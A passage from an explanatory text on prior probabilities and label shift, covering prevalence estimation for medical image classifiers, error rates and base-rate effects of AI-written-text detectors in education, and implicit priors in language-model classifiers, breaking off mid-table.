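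The argument reverses when the features cause the outcome. If a model predicts lung cancer from how much people smoke, a town with more smokers will have more cancer, but the risk for a given amount of smoking may stay the same. Raising everyone's predicted risk to reflect the town's higher cancer rate would then count smoking twice.

Label shift is plausible here because the disease causes the image features, but it isn't guaranteed. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that a class may consist of several subgroups. If one subgroup grows, the class becomes more common and its typical features change. This would happen to a hospital's images if there were an influx of patients with early disease. González and colleagues warn that the label shift condition is hard to meet or verify in practice, and none of the estimation methods they tested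 was robust to every kind of shift they simulated.

### Prevalence from the share of flagged patients

If label shift holds, the classifier has the same sensitivity and false positive rate at both hospitals. The share of patients it flags is then

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

and solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

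With the numbers above, the disease rate is (31 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 30%. Of 1,000 patients, 300 are sick. The classifier flags 240 of them and 70 of the 700 healthy patients, for a total of 310, or 31%.

The flagged share is a close estimate of the prevalence here only because the 60 misses and 70 false alarms nearly cancel. At a true prevalence of 1%, the classifier would flag 10.7% of patients.

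Lipton and colleagues describe a case where a classifier flags too few patients. It was trained on data with 0.1% pneumonia, and it flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. They suspect that the true rate in January is even higher, because the classifier learned a prior that is now too low and tends to predict "healthy" when uncertain. For example, a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.04% would fit the earlier months and imply a January prevalence of 8.3%.

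With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each possible decision. Suppose that a classifier sorts X-rays into normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and that the developers measured how often it makes each decision for each true class. This table of rates is a confusion matrix:

| Decision | If normal | If pneumonia | If tuberculosis | Share of decisions at the new hospital |
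|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 15% | 10% | 67.0% |
| Pneumonia | 8% | 75% | 20% | 22.6% |
| Tuberculosis | 2% | 10% | 70% | 10.4% |

Each row is an equation. The top one is 0.90 × normal + 0.15 × pneumonia + 0.10 × tuberculosis = 0.67. The only class frequencies that satisfy all three equations are 70% normal, 20% pneumonia and 10% tuberculosis.

Epidemiologists used a version of this method in 1966. Lipton and colleagues adapted it to modern classifiers by solving directly for the ratio of each class's new frequency to its old one. The developers can use these ratios to correct the predictions or to retrain the classifier with weighted cases. The method requires label shift, old data containing every class that occurs at the new hospital, and a confusion matrix whose equations have a single solution. The last condition fails if the classifier cannot distinguish two of the classes.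 The method works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, because it uses only the classifier's decisions and their measured error rates.

Under the same conditions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the shares of the classifier's decisions that go to each class have changed. A hospital can therefore test for label shift by comparing the classifier's decisions on old and new images, without comparing the images themselves. If the label shift assumption does not hold, however, a new scanner can also change these shares, even when the disease rate stays the same.

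Chance variation can make the formula give an impossible prevalence. If the two-class classifier flagged only 8% of a small group, which is below its usual false positive rate, the estimate would be −3%. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, avoid this by searching only valid class frequencies for those that make the observed decisions most probable. With two classes, this replaces a negative estimate with zero.

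### Repeated correction of the prior

The flagged share ignores the difference between a patient with a 51% probability of disease and one with 99%. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, described a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general technique for estimating something when part of the data, here the diagnoses, is missing. The steps are:

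1. Start with the class frequencies in the training data as the prior.
2. Correct every new patient's probability for the current prior.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all new patients, and use the average as the next prior.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prior stops changing.

Suppose the classifier from the old hospital gives only two probabilities of disease, 47.1% for the patients it flags and 2.4% for the others. At the new hospital it flags 31% of patients. In the first round the prior is still 10%, so the probabilities need no correction. Their average is 0.31 × 47.1% + 0.69 × 2.4%, or 16.3%.

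In the second round, the prior odds are 0.163/0.837, or 0.194. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 1.55, or a probability of 60.8%. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.22, which lowers the probability to 4.1%. The new average probability is 21.7%.

| Round | Prior | Flagged patients | Other patients | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 16.3% |
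| 2 | 16.3% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 21.7% |
| 3 | 21.7% | 68.9% | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 25.4% | 73.1% | 7.0% | 27.5% |
| Final | 30% | 77.4% | 8.7% | 30% |

Each round adjusts the estimated class frequencies to make the new images more probable, until no small change would increase that probability further. The first average, 16.3%, is also the prevalence under covariate shift. Later rounds move away from it because, under label shift, each patient's probability must rise with the prior.

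The final answer matches the one from the flagged share because this classifier gives only two different probabilities. With a full range of probabilities, expectation-maximisation has more information to use. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with equal classes and applied it to test sets in which the true share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%:

| True share | Expectation-maximisation | Confusion matrix | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after expectation-maximisation | Accuracy with the true share |
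|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The confusion matrix may have done worse partly because the researchers measured it on the network's training cases. A network usually makes fewer errors on those than on new cases, and underestimated error rates pull the estimate towards the middle, as happened here. González and colleagues describe the standard remedy of measuring the rates on cases not used for training.

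Saerens and colleagues also provide a test of whether the class frequencies have changed. It compares how probable the new data are under the old prior and under the estimated one. In ten repetitions, the test detected the change every time for each share other than 50%, and gave no false alarms at 50%.

### Why calibration matters for one method

Expectation-maximisation uses the classifier's probabilities directly, so calibration errors affect its estimate. Suppose the classifier overstates the odds of disease by half, giving flagged patients a 57% probability of disease and the others 3.6%. It still flags the same patients, so the disease rate estimated from the flagged share remains 30%, while expectation-maximisation gives 40%.

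Temperature scaling does not remove this kind of error, because it adds no constant to the log odds. Sipka and colleagues report that Alexandari and colleagues added a constant for each class before running expectation-maximisation. This combination estimated new frequencies better than Lipton and colleagues' method and became known as hard to beat. In Sipka and colleagues' own experiments, their improved confusion-matrix method outperformed it in most cases, but not all.

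Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, try to avoid the need for full calibration. Their method first counts the predicted classes of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, uses the current count to correct each prediction, and adds the resulting class to the count. Each correction has to get the most probable class right, but not its probability. The method beat expectation-maximisation on handwritten digits and small photographs. It assumes that the classifier is confident and correct about most cases, which is more easily achieved with digits than with ambiguous scans.

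### When the false positive rate changes too

Suppose the new hospital has an older scanner, and its blurred images raise the false positive rate from 10% to 17%. If 22% of its patients have the disease, the classifier flags 0.22 × 80% + 0.78 × 17% of them, which is again 31%. The formula uses the old false positive rate, so it still gives a prevalence of 30%. Expectation-maximisation also gives 30% with the two probabilities from the old hospital.

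More images would not reveal the mistake, because several combinations of prevalence and false positive rate produce the same flagged share:

| Actual false positive rate | Actual prevalence | Actual predictive value | Estimated prevalence | Estimated predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 89% | 30% | 77% |
| 10% | 30% | 77% | 30% | 77% |
| 17% | 22% | 57% | 30% | 77% |
| 25% | 11% | 28% | 30% | 77% |

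Detailed scores can sometimes help test the label shift assumption. Under label shift, the distribution of scores at the new hospital must be a mixture of the old distributions for sick and healthy patients. If no mixture fits, the assumption is wrong. A good fit is weaker evidence, because blurred images of healthy lungs might receive the same scores as images of diseased lungs.

Knowing the prevalence from another source allows a better check. In *Shift Happens*, Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) consider a country that has records of past diagnoses but never took the measurements the classifier uses. If such records show a prevalence of 22%, the classifier should flag 25% of patients under label shift, so if it flags 31%, something else has changed.

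Heiser and colleagues then adjust all the predictions so that their average equals the known prevalence, without assuming any particular kind of shift. In the example, multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor to reach an average of 22% gives flagged patients a probability of 62% and the others 4%, whereas the correct values are 57% and 6%. The adjustment corrects the average but cannot recover the evidence lost in the blurred images.

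### The spectrum effect

Even with identical scanners, sensitivity and specificity often differ between patient populations. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, such as blood sugar in diabetes. A test with measurement error mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off. How many people are near it, and on which side, depends on the population.

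A pregnancy test, for instance, would seem more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the general population. The women at the clinic are mostly either clearly pregnant or friends and relatives who aren't pregnant, while the general population includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

This conflicts with the argument that diseases satisfy label shift because they cause their signs. A severe case and a mild case may each look the same at every hospital, but if one hospital has more severe cases, its sick patients as a group look different. The causal argument holds for each degree of severity, but label shift requires the full mix of sick patients to look the same at both hospitals.

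A test's accuracy can differ widely between groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in people with high systolic blood pressure and 17.0 in people with lower pressure. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. About a third of the meta-analyses showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence.

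That range matters a good deal in the example. The false positive rate is 10% at the old hospital, where prevalence is also 10%. If the rate rises by 0.1 points for each additional point of prevalence, a flagged share of 31% corresponds to a prevalence of 28%. If it rises by 0.5 points, the prevalence is 23%, almost as far from the estimate as with the old scanner. Sensitivity typically rises with prevalence too, which would lower these figures further. Estimates that assume fixed error rates will therefore tend to exaggerate the difference between two hospitals.

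Correcting only the prevalence is also unsafe when the patients in the original study were poorly chosen. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a family doctor reads about a test for bacterial infection with 97% sensitivity and specificity. The study compared hospital patients with infections to orthopaedic patients without them. At the doctor's own prevalence of 10%, Bayes' rule gives a positive predictive value of 78%. But in the general population the test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so the predictive value is 50%.

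### A range in place of a single estimate

The prevalence estimate also has sampling error. Suppose the developers measured sensitivity on 100 sick patients and the false positive rate on 900 healthy ones, and the new hospital has classified 1,000 patients. The estimate of 30% then has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from 24% to 36%. A worse classifier gives a wider interval because the formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate.

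This calculation relies on approximations that can fail in small samples. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, instead put an interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and the share of each decision, and accept any class frequencies consistent with some combination of values in those intervals. In a simple version for the example, the sensitivity lies between 72% and 88%, the false positive rate between 8% and 12%, and the flagged share between 28% and 34%. The lowest possible prevalence is (28 − 12)/(88 − 12), or 21%, and the highest is (34 − 8)/(72 − 8), or 41%. The range is wide because it allows for errors in all three measurements that push the estimate the same way.

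Li and colleagues used their ranges to build prediction sets, lists of classes that should contain the true one 90% of the time. When they treated the estimated class frequencies as exact, the lists left out the true class too often in small samples or after extreme shifts. Lists that allowed for uncertainty in those estimates met the 90% target.

They also moved a classifier of street images from Singapore to Boston, where label shift probably does not hold. Even with the true class frequencies, the lists contained the right class less than 90% of the time. The lists made with the wider ranges still reached 90%, but partly by luck, because the extra width happened to cover the changes in the images as well. Collecting more unlabelled images narrows the ranges and reduces this protection, so it can make the lists less reliable.

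A hospital that knows only a range for its prevalence can compare classifiers across that range. Suppose a rival classifier has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%. It makes fewer errors than the original at any prevalence below 29%. But if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the original is better at any prevalence above 7%. For a hospital that expects a prevalence between 10% and 30%, the rival is therefore better over most of the range if the two errors are equally bad, and the original is better over all of it if a miss is five times as bad.

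*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a single score. The user supplies the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, and a range for the prevalence. The score averages the net benefit over that range, correcting the predictions for each prevalence. The average is uniform in log odds, so for a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000. If the average were uniform in prevalence instead, about 90% of the weight would fall above 1 in 1,000.

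In one analysis of predicted deaths in intensive care, the model ranked patients by risk more accurately among African American patients than among white patients, so AUC alone would have suggested that it worked better for African American patients. But its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for them, and its accuracy was consistently lower for them across the range of prevalences. The public data contained too few African American patients to generalise from this result.

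### Following a rate that drifts

Disease rates also change within one hospital, for example with the seasons. Rerunning expectation-maximisation on every past image would be slow and would mix old rates with new ones. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) describes a method that updates the estimate after each new case. It starts from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution used to smooth the spam filter's counts to many classes. It also uses the data to adjust the distribution's imaginary cases. On two large collections of photographs, its estimates were closer to the true frequencies than those of earlier methods.

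Their analysis shows that an online estimate cannot be both fast and precise. For example, if a simple running average of the flagged share gives each new patient a weight of 1%, it moves halfway to the new level within about 70 patients of a sudden change, but the resulting prevalence estimate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. With a weight of 0.1%, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points, but moving halfway takes about 700 patients. A hospital would prefer the larger weight if it expects an outbreak and the smaller one if its population is ageing slowly. Flores and colleagues list as future research the problem of estimating a drifting prevalence while correcting predictions for it.

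### When a few new diagnoses are worth more

If label shift holds, the new hospital can estimate its disease prevalence from unlabelled images. In the example, the classifier's results for 1,000 patients, combined with the old hospital's error rates, give an estimate about as precise as 250 confirmed diagnoses from a random sample of the new hospital's patients.

With the old scanner, the estimate of 30% is nearly 8 percentage points too high, and collecting more images would not reduce the error. A random sample of 30 diagnosed patients would have a standard error of about the same size, so a somewhat larger sample would give a more accurate estimate.

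The hospital can use the classifier to choose whom to diagnose. Suppose doctors diagnose 50 randomly chosen flagged patients and 50 randomly chosen others. Given the true rates, they would expect to find the disease in about 57% of the flagged group and 6% of the others. Weighting these rates by the shares of patients flagged and not flagged gives an estimated prevalence of 0.31 × 57% + 0.69 × 6%, or 22%. Its standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 4.1 for 100 patients chosen without regard to the flags. This calculation does not assume label shift, since every rate in it comes from the new hospital.

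The same 100 diagnoses also provide a direct estimate of the predictive value. A result of 57% among 50 flagged patients has a 95% interval from about 43% to 71%, which excludes the 77% estimated from the unlabelled images. The patients need to be chosen at random, because those who already have a confirmed diagnosis are often those whose symptoms worried a doctor.

Collecting new diagnoses is therefore better when the scanner, the referral pattern or the severity of disease differs between the hospitals, or when a wrong probability would change treatment. The methods that use unlabelled images are more useful when the equipment and patients are similar, when confirming a diagnosis takes months or a biopsy, or when the disease is very rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 100 patients will usually contain no cases.

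## Detectors of AI-written text: when the base rate is unknown

Some teachers use a detector, a program that classifies a text as written by a person or by a language model. They have to interpret its result without a prior based on counted class frequencies. A hospital can find its disease rate by diagnosing a random sample of patients, but a university has no comparable test for who wrote an essay. The share of students who submit AI-written text has also been changing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

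### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Turnitin, a company known for its plagiarism software, added an AI detector in April 2023 and claimed a false positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt University turned the detector off that August. It had sent Turnitin 75,000 papers in 2022, and its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimates that the detector could have wrongly labelled about 750 of them as AI-written. The university also objected that Turnitin did not explain in detail how the detector worked.

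The estimate treats all 75,000 papers as human work, which is reasonable for 2022. It gives the number of honest students at risk, but not the share of flags that would be wrong, which depends on the base rate. Suppose the detector catches 90% of AI-written papers. If 5% of the papers were AI-written, it would flag 3,375 AI-written papers and about 710 human-written ones, so 17% of its flags would be wrong. If half the papers were AI-written, only 1% of its flags would be wrong.

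The false positive rate also depends on the unit of text. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Turnitin reports a rate below 1% for documents and below 4% for sentences. At 4%, a 50-sentence essay by an honest student would contain two flagged sentences on average.

OpenAI's own detector was much weaker. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). Its likelihood ratio was therefore 2.9, so a flag raises a prior of 5% to only 13%. OpenAI released the detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

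### A range of priors and the break-even prior

If nobody knows the prior, one can report the posterior for several priors. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 90. For 1,000 essays, it gives these results:

| Share of essays that are AI-written | AI-written essays flagged | Other essays flagged | Probability that a flagged essay is AI-written |
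|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 5% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 20% | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 50% | 450 | 5 | 99% |

A university can also start from the certainty it requires and work out how common AI-written essays would have to be. If it requires a posterior of c, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

break-even prior odds = (c / (1 − c)) / likelihood ratio

If a detector is 90 times as likely to flag an AI-written essay as a human-written one, 95% certainty that a flagged essay is AI-written requires prior odds of 19/90, or 0.21, which corresponds to a prior of about 17%. For 99% certainty, the prior must be 52%. A committee that requires 95% certainty therefore needs to know only whether the share of AI-written essays exceeds 17%, not the exact share.

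Some detectors report a percentage instead of a flag. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) discusses an essay that a detector labels "98% AI-generated". The number might be a posterior probability, the share of sentences that resemble AI text, or a rescaled score. Even a calibrated posterior needs the same prior correction as the tumour model. If half of the calibration texts were AI-written, a posterior of 98% falls to 72% where 5% of essays are AI-written, and to 33% where 1% are.

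### Error rates in recent tests

Wheeler (2026) argues in *Pangram is good* that a detector's accuracy matters little, because nobody knows what share of text is AI-written outside artificial test collections. The false positive and false negative rates matter more, and independent researchers have measured them.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews and novels, and on AI-written counterparts. Across the six genres, the three commercial detectors had false positive rates of at most 0.8% (Pangram), 2.2% (OriginalityAI) and 2.4% (GPTZero). The rate for RoBERTa, an open-source detector, ranged from 31% to 78%. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold to maximise sensitivity minus the false positive rate on the same passages.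 Such a threshold minimises total errors only if half the texts are AI-written.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first set a cap on false positives, such as 0.5%, and then adjust the detector's threshold to meet it. A cap requires no prior, and it limits the risk to an honest student whatever other students do. But it does not guarantee a high posterior. If 1% of essays are AI-written, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written is only 65%.

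Epoch AI, a research group, tested June 2026 versions of detectors on 495 passages that well-known authors wrote before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or higher if the passages are not independent. The detectors missed at most 1% of AI texts written from a simple prompt, but 10% to 18% of those in which the model imitated a particular author.

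Students can also run AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most text from one such program. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts after a different humanizer had processed them. If half of all AI-written essays went through a humanizer that effective, the example detector's sensitivity would fall from 90% to 47%, and the posterior at a 5% prior from 83% to 71%.

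The evidence closest to coursework comes from admissions essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays from 2020 to 2022, when applicants had practically no access to ChatGPT. But each applicant submitted about five essays, and 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one flagged. If a university checked all of a student's work over several years, an honest student would be even more likely to be flagged at least once.

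### When the false positive rate differs between writers

If the false positive rate is 10% for some writers instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9. At a 5% prior, the posterior then falls from 83% to 32%. The prior needed for a 95% posterior rises from 17% to 68%.

An overall false-positive rate can hide differences between groups of students. If the rate is 10% for 5% of honest students and 0.5% for the rest, the average is just under 1%, but the small group receives about half of all false flags.

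In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. With a 61% false positive rate, a flag from even a detector that caught every AI-written essay would raise the probability that an essay was AI-written from a prior of 5% to only 8%.

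Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the words of a text. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does text with a limited vocabulary. The share of TOEFL essays flagged fell to 12% when they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, and the share of American essays flagged rose to 57% when they had it simplify them. They note that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old language model.

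Later results are mixed. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who submitted English test scores. Schnell describes a 2024 study in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found no bias against non-native writers. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector for Czech. Non-native Czech was harder to predict than native Czech, probably because grammatical errors outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled English learners' essays as AI-written more often.

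Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had produced before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Professional editing of the same manuscripts lowered one detector's rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%, so style affects the results even when the author and content stay the same.

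There is less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports only anecdotes that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI-generated text. It also reports Turnitin's claim that its detector's results differ between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words.

A university can test its detector separately for each group of writers, using essays from before ChatGPT. A hundred old essays by non-native writers would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% false positive rate from a 1% rate. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) considers error rates easier to establish for standardised tests, which have fixed questions and many authentic answers, than for open-ended writing.

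### AI use and AI-written text

Surveys of students' AI use give very different figures, partly because they count different things. According to *DoPE* (2026), the HEPI/Kortext survey found that 88% of British undergraduates used generative AI for assessments in 2025, up from 53% in 2024. But a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theory has used AI for an assessment without submitting any AI-written text.

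Isley and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which 30% of college applicants had used AI to help write their personal essays, and a fifth of those, or 6% of all applicants, had used it to produce a final draft. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) reports that in a single class, an expert judged 1 of 36 submissions to be largely AI-generated, and the student admitted it. Two detectors' scores for the same submissions differed by an average of 26 percentage points.

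Using each figure as the prior for the example detector gives these posteriors:

| What the figure counts | Share | Posterior after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used AI for assessments | 88% | 99.8% |
| Applicants who used AI to help with an essay | 30% | 97% |
| Applicants who used AI for a final draft | 6% | 85% |
| Submissions that were largely AI-generated | 3% | 72% |

Only the last two rows describe something close to what the detector tests for. Both figures may be too low, since applicants may not admit to using AI and the expert may have missed some cases.

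Text that a student wrote and a model then polished is harder to classify. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of published abstracts. Detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. Suppose 5% of essays are AI-written, 20% are students' own work with AI polishing, and 75% are unaided. If a detector flags 90% of the AI-written essays, 40% of the polished ones and 1% of the unaided ones, then out of 1,000 essays it flags, on average, 45 that are AI-written, 80 that are polished and 7.5 that are unaided. Of the students flagged, 34% broke the rules if polishing is allowed, and 94% did if it is forbidden.

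### When AI-written essays become more common

The admissions programme prohibited AI-written essays, but the share that GPTZero flagged rose from 9% in 2023 to 22% in 2024 and 29% in 2025. If we use these shares as priors, which is reasonable when the false positive rate is so low, the posterior for the example detector rises from 90% to 96% and then 97%, even though the detector itself has not changed.

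The admissions data also limit how many of GPTZero's flags can be wrong, whatever the prior. If people had written every essay in 2025, GPTZero would have flagged about 0.3% of them, its highest rate before ChatGPT. It flagged 29%, so at most about 1 flag in 100 was wrong. In 2023, the limit was 1 in 30. This assumes that the false positive rate hasn't changed, but it may have if people have started to write more like the models they use.

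Differences in flag rates between fields may also reflect differences in AI use. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues describe this as uneven behaviour by the detectors. But Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, 74 of which were in theology, so greater AI use among theologians is a more likely explanation than a high false positive rate.

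The posterior can fall again if a detector deters students from submitting AI-written essays. If the share of essays written by AI drops from 20% to 2%, the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written drops from 96% to 65%.

### Other students' essays as evidence

Using the base rate makes the case against a student depend partly on what other students did. With the priors above, an honest applicant with a flagged essay would have been assigned a 10% probability of innocence in 2023 and less than 3% in 2025, without having done anything differently.

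Ignoring the frequency would still amount to assuming that half of all essays are AI-written, as with spam in Graham's filter.

Using separate frequencies for different groups is harder to justify and raises the same choice of reference class as the cab problem. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. With these percentages as priors, a likelihood ratio of 90 gives posterior probabilities of 99.5% and 98%, so nationality hardly matters. A ratio of 2.9, like that of OpenAI's classifier, gives 87% and 64%. The group's frequency therefore makes the most difference when the evidence about the individual is weak and an accusation is hardest to defend.

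A fairer rule would be to use the frequency when deciding which flags to follow up, but to accuse a student only if the evidence is strong enough even at the lowest plausible prior. Raising a prior of 1% to a posterior of 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99, or 1,881. A flag from the example detector has a likelihood ratio of 90, so other evidence must contribute a factor of 21. A conversation about the essay could provide this if 84% of students who submitted AI-written text but only 4% of the others were unable to explain their argument, and if the result of the conversation were independent of the flag within each class.

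A second detector adds little evidence, because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. If the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested had erred independently, all seven would have agreed in flagging at most about 3 of the 91 TOEFL essays, but they agreed on 18. A reader's suspicion is also weak evidence. Isley and colleagues gave admissions officers a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, 68% were in that half. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise a 5% prior to 10%.

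The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* calls Turnitin's result "information, not an indictment". Karr and colleagues recommend also looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation. Schnell also suggests oral examinations, but warns that performance depends partly on verbal fluency. Non-native speakers might therefore face a higher false positive rate in oral examinations too.

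## Language models as classifiers without counted frequencies

A teacher who uses a detector can choose a prior and combine it with the detector's result. This is harder when a language model makes the whole judgment. Suppose a company uses a model to sort messages into complaints, questions and orders, but gives it no sorted examples and no figures for how common each class is. The model's answers still favour some classes over others, much as if it had a prior.

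### What takes the place of a prior

Part of this preference comes from the text a language model is trained on. The model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of writing, so it tends to give common words a high probability. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, warn that a model can seem confident in a label only because the label is common in that writing. How often people write about something is also a poor guide to how often it happens, since a rare, deadly disease may be written about more than a common, mild one.

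In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a classifier can answer medical questions using only counts from text. They built a naive Bayes classifier, like the spam filter, for 719 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Each question had five possible diagnoses, so guessing would score 20%. They estimated the prior for each diagnosis from how often a language model's training text mentioned it, and the likelihood of each symptom from how often it occurred together with the diagnosis. With the training text of OLMo 7B, the classifier answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for the model itself. For LLaMA 65B, the classifier scored 44.5% and the model 47.0%.

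However, the classifier and OLMo were often right on different questions. Both were right on 24.8% of the questions, not far above the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. OLMo therefore seems to do something other than add up counts, even though that method is equally accurate.

A label's wording can also affect its probability. "Complaint" and "negative feedback" could describe the same messages, but a model may give one phrase a higher probability whatever the message contains. The order of the options can change an answer too, so Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, averaged over different orders in one of their tests of models' knowledge of American statistics.

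If the user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, the model may also treat them as a sample of the class frequencies. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and labels common in its training text. They proposed measuring this bias by giving the model a content-free input, such as "N/A", then correcting for it by dividing each label's probability for a real case by its probability for the content-free input and rescaling the results to sum to one.

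Suppose a model gives "N/A" a 60% probability of being a positive review, and gives a real review 55%. Dividing the real review's probabilities by those for "N/A" (55/60 for positive and 45/40 for negative) and rescaling the results to sum to 100% lowers the real review's probability of being positive to 45%, so the model now classifies it as negative. This is the same prior correction as in the tumour model. The old prior is the model's answer to "N/A", and the new one treats the classes as equally likely, as in Graham's spam filter.

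### The average prediction as an implicit prior

One can also estimate a model's preference from real cases. The implicit prior of a class is the average probability that the model gives it over a set of cases, which need no labels:

implicit prior of class k = (sum of P(k | case) over all n cases) / n

If a model gives 40 messages a 90% probability of being complaints and 60 others a 20% probability, its implicit prior for complaints is the average, (40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.2)/100, or 48%. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) also add 0.001 to each class's average before rescaling, so that a class the model never predicts does not get a prior of zero.

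For a calibrated classifier, this average equals the true class frequency. For example, the predictions of the calibrated program in the first section average 10%, the actual share of class A. But a model with the right average is not necessarily calibrated, because it can still give the wrong probability to every case.

Expectation-maximisation, the repeated correction from the hospital example, can use the implicit prior when a model's training frequencies are unknown. It compares the model's average prediction on new cases with the implicit prior and treats a difference as a change in the class frequencies.

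Starting from the true frequencies, when they are known, can make a biased model worse. Suppose that 60% of sentences are neutral, but the model's average probability for "neutral" is 41%. If the method starts from 60%, it treats the gap as a fall in the share of neutral sentences and lowers the probability of "neutral" further, even if that share hasn't changed. If it starts from 41%, it doesn't change the predictions until the average changes.

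### Five tasks with resampled class frequencies

Iqbal and colleagues tested this correction in October 2026 on typed decision models, which return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. The main one was Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. They resampled the test cases of five public datasets to change the class frequencies, and measured the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy in percentage points:

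| Task | Classes | Calibration error before resampling | Change from label-free correction after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 64 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
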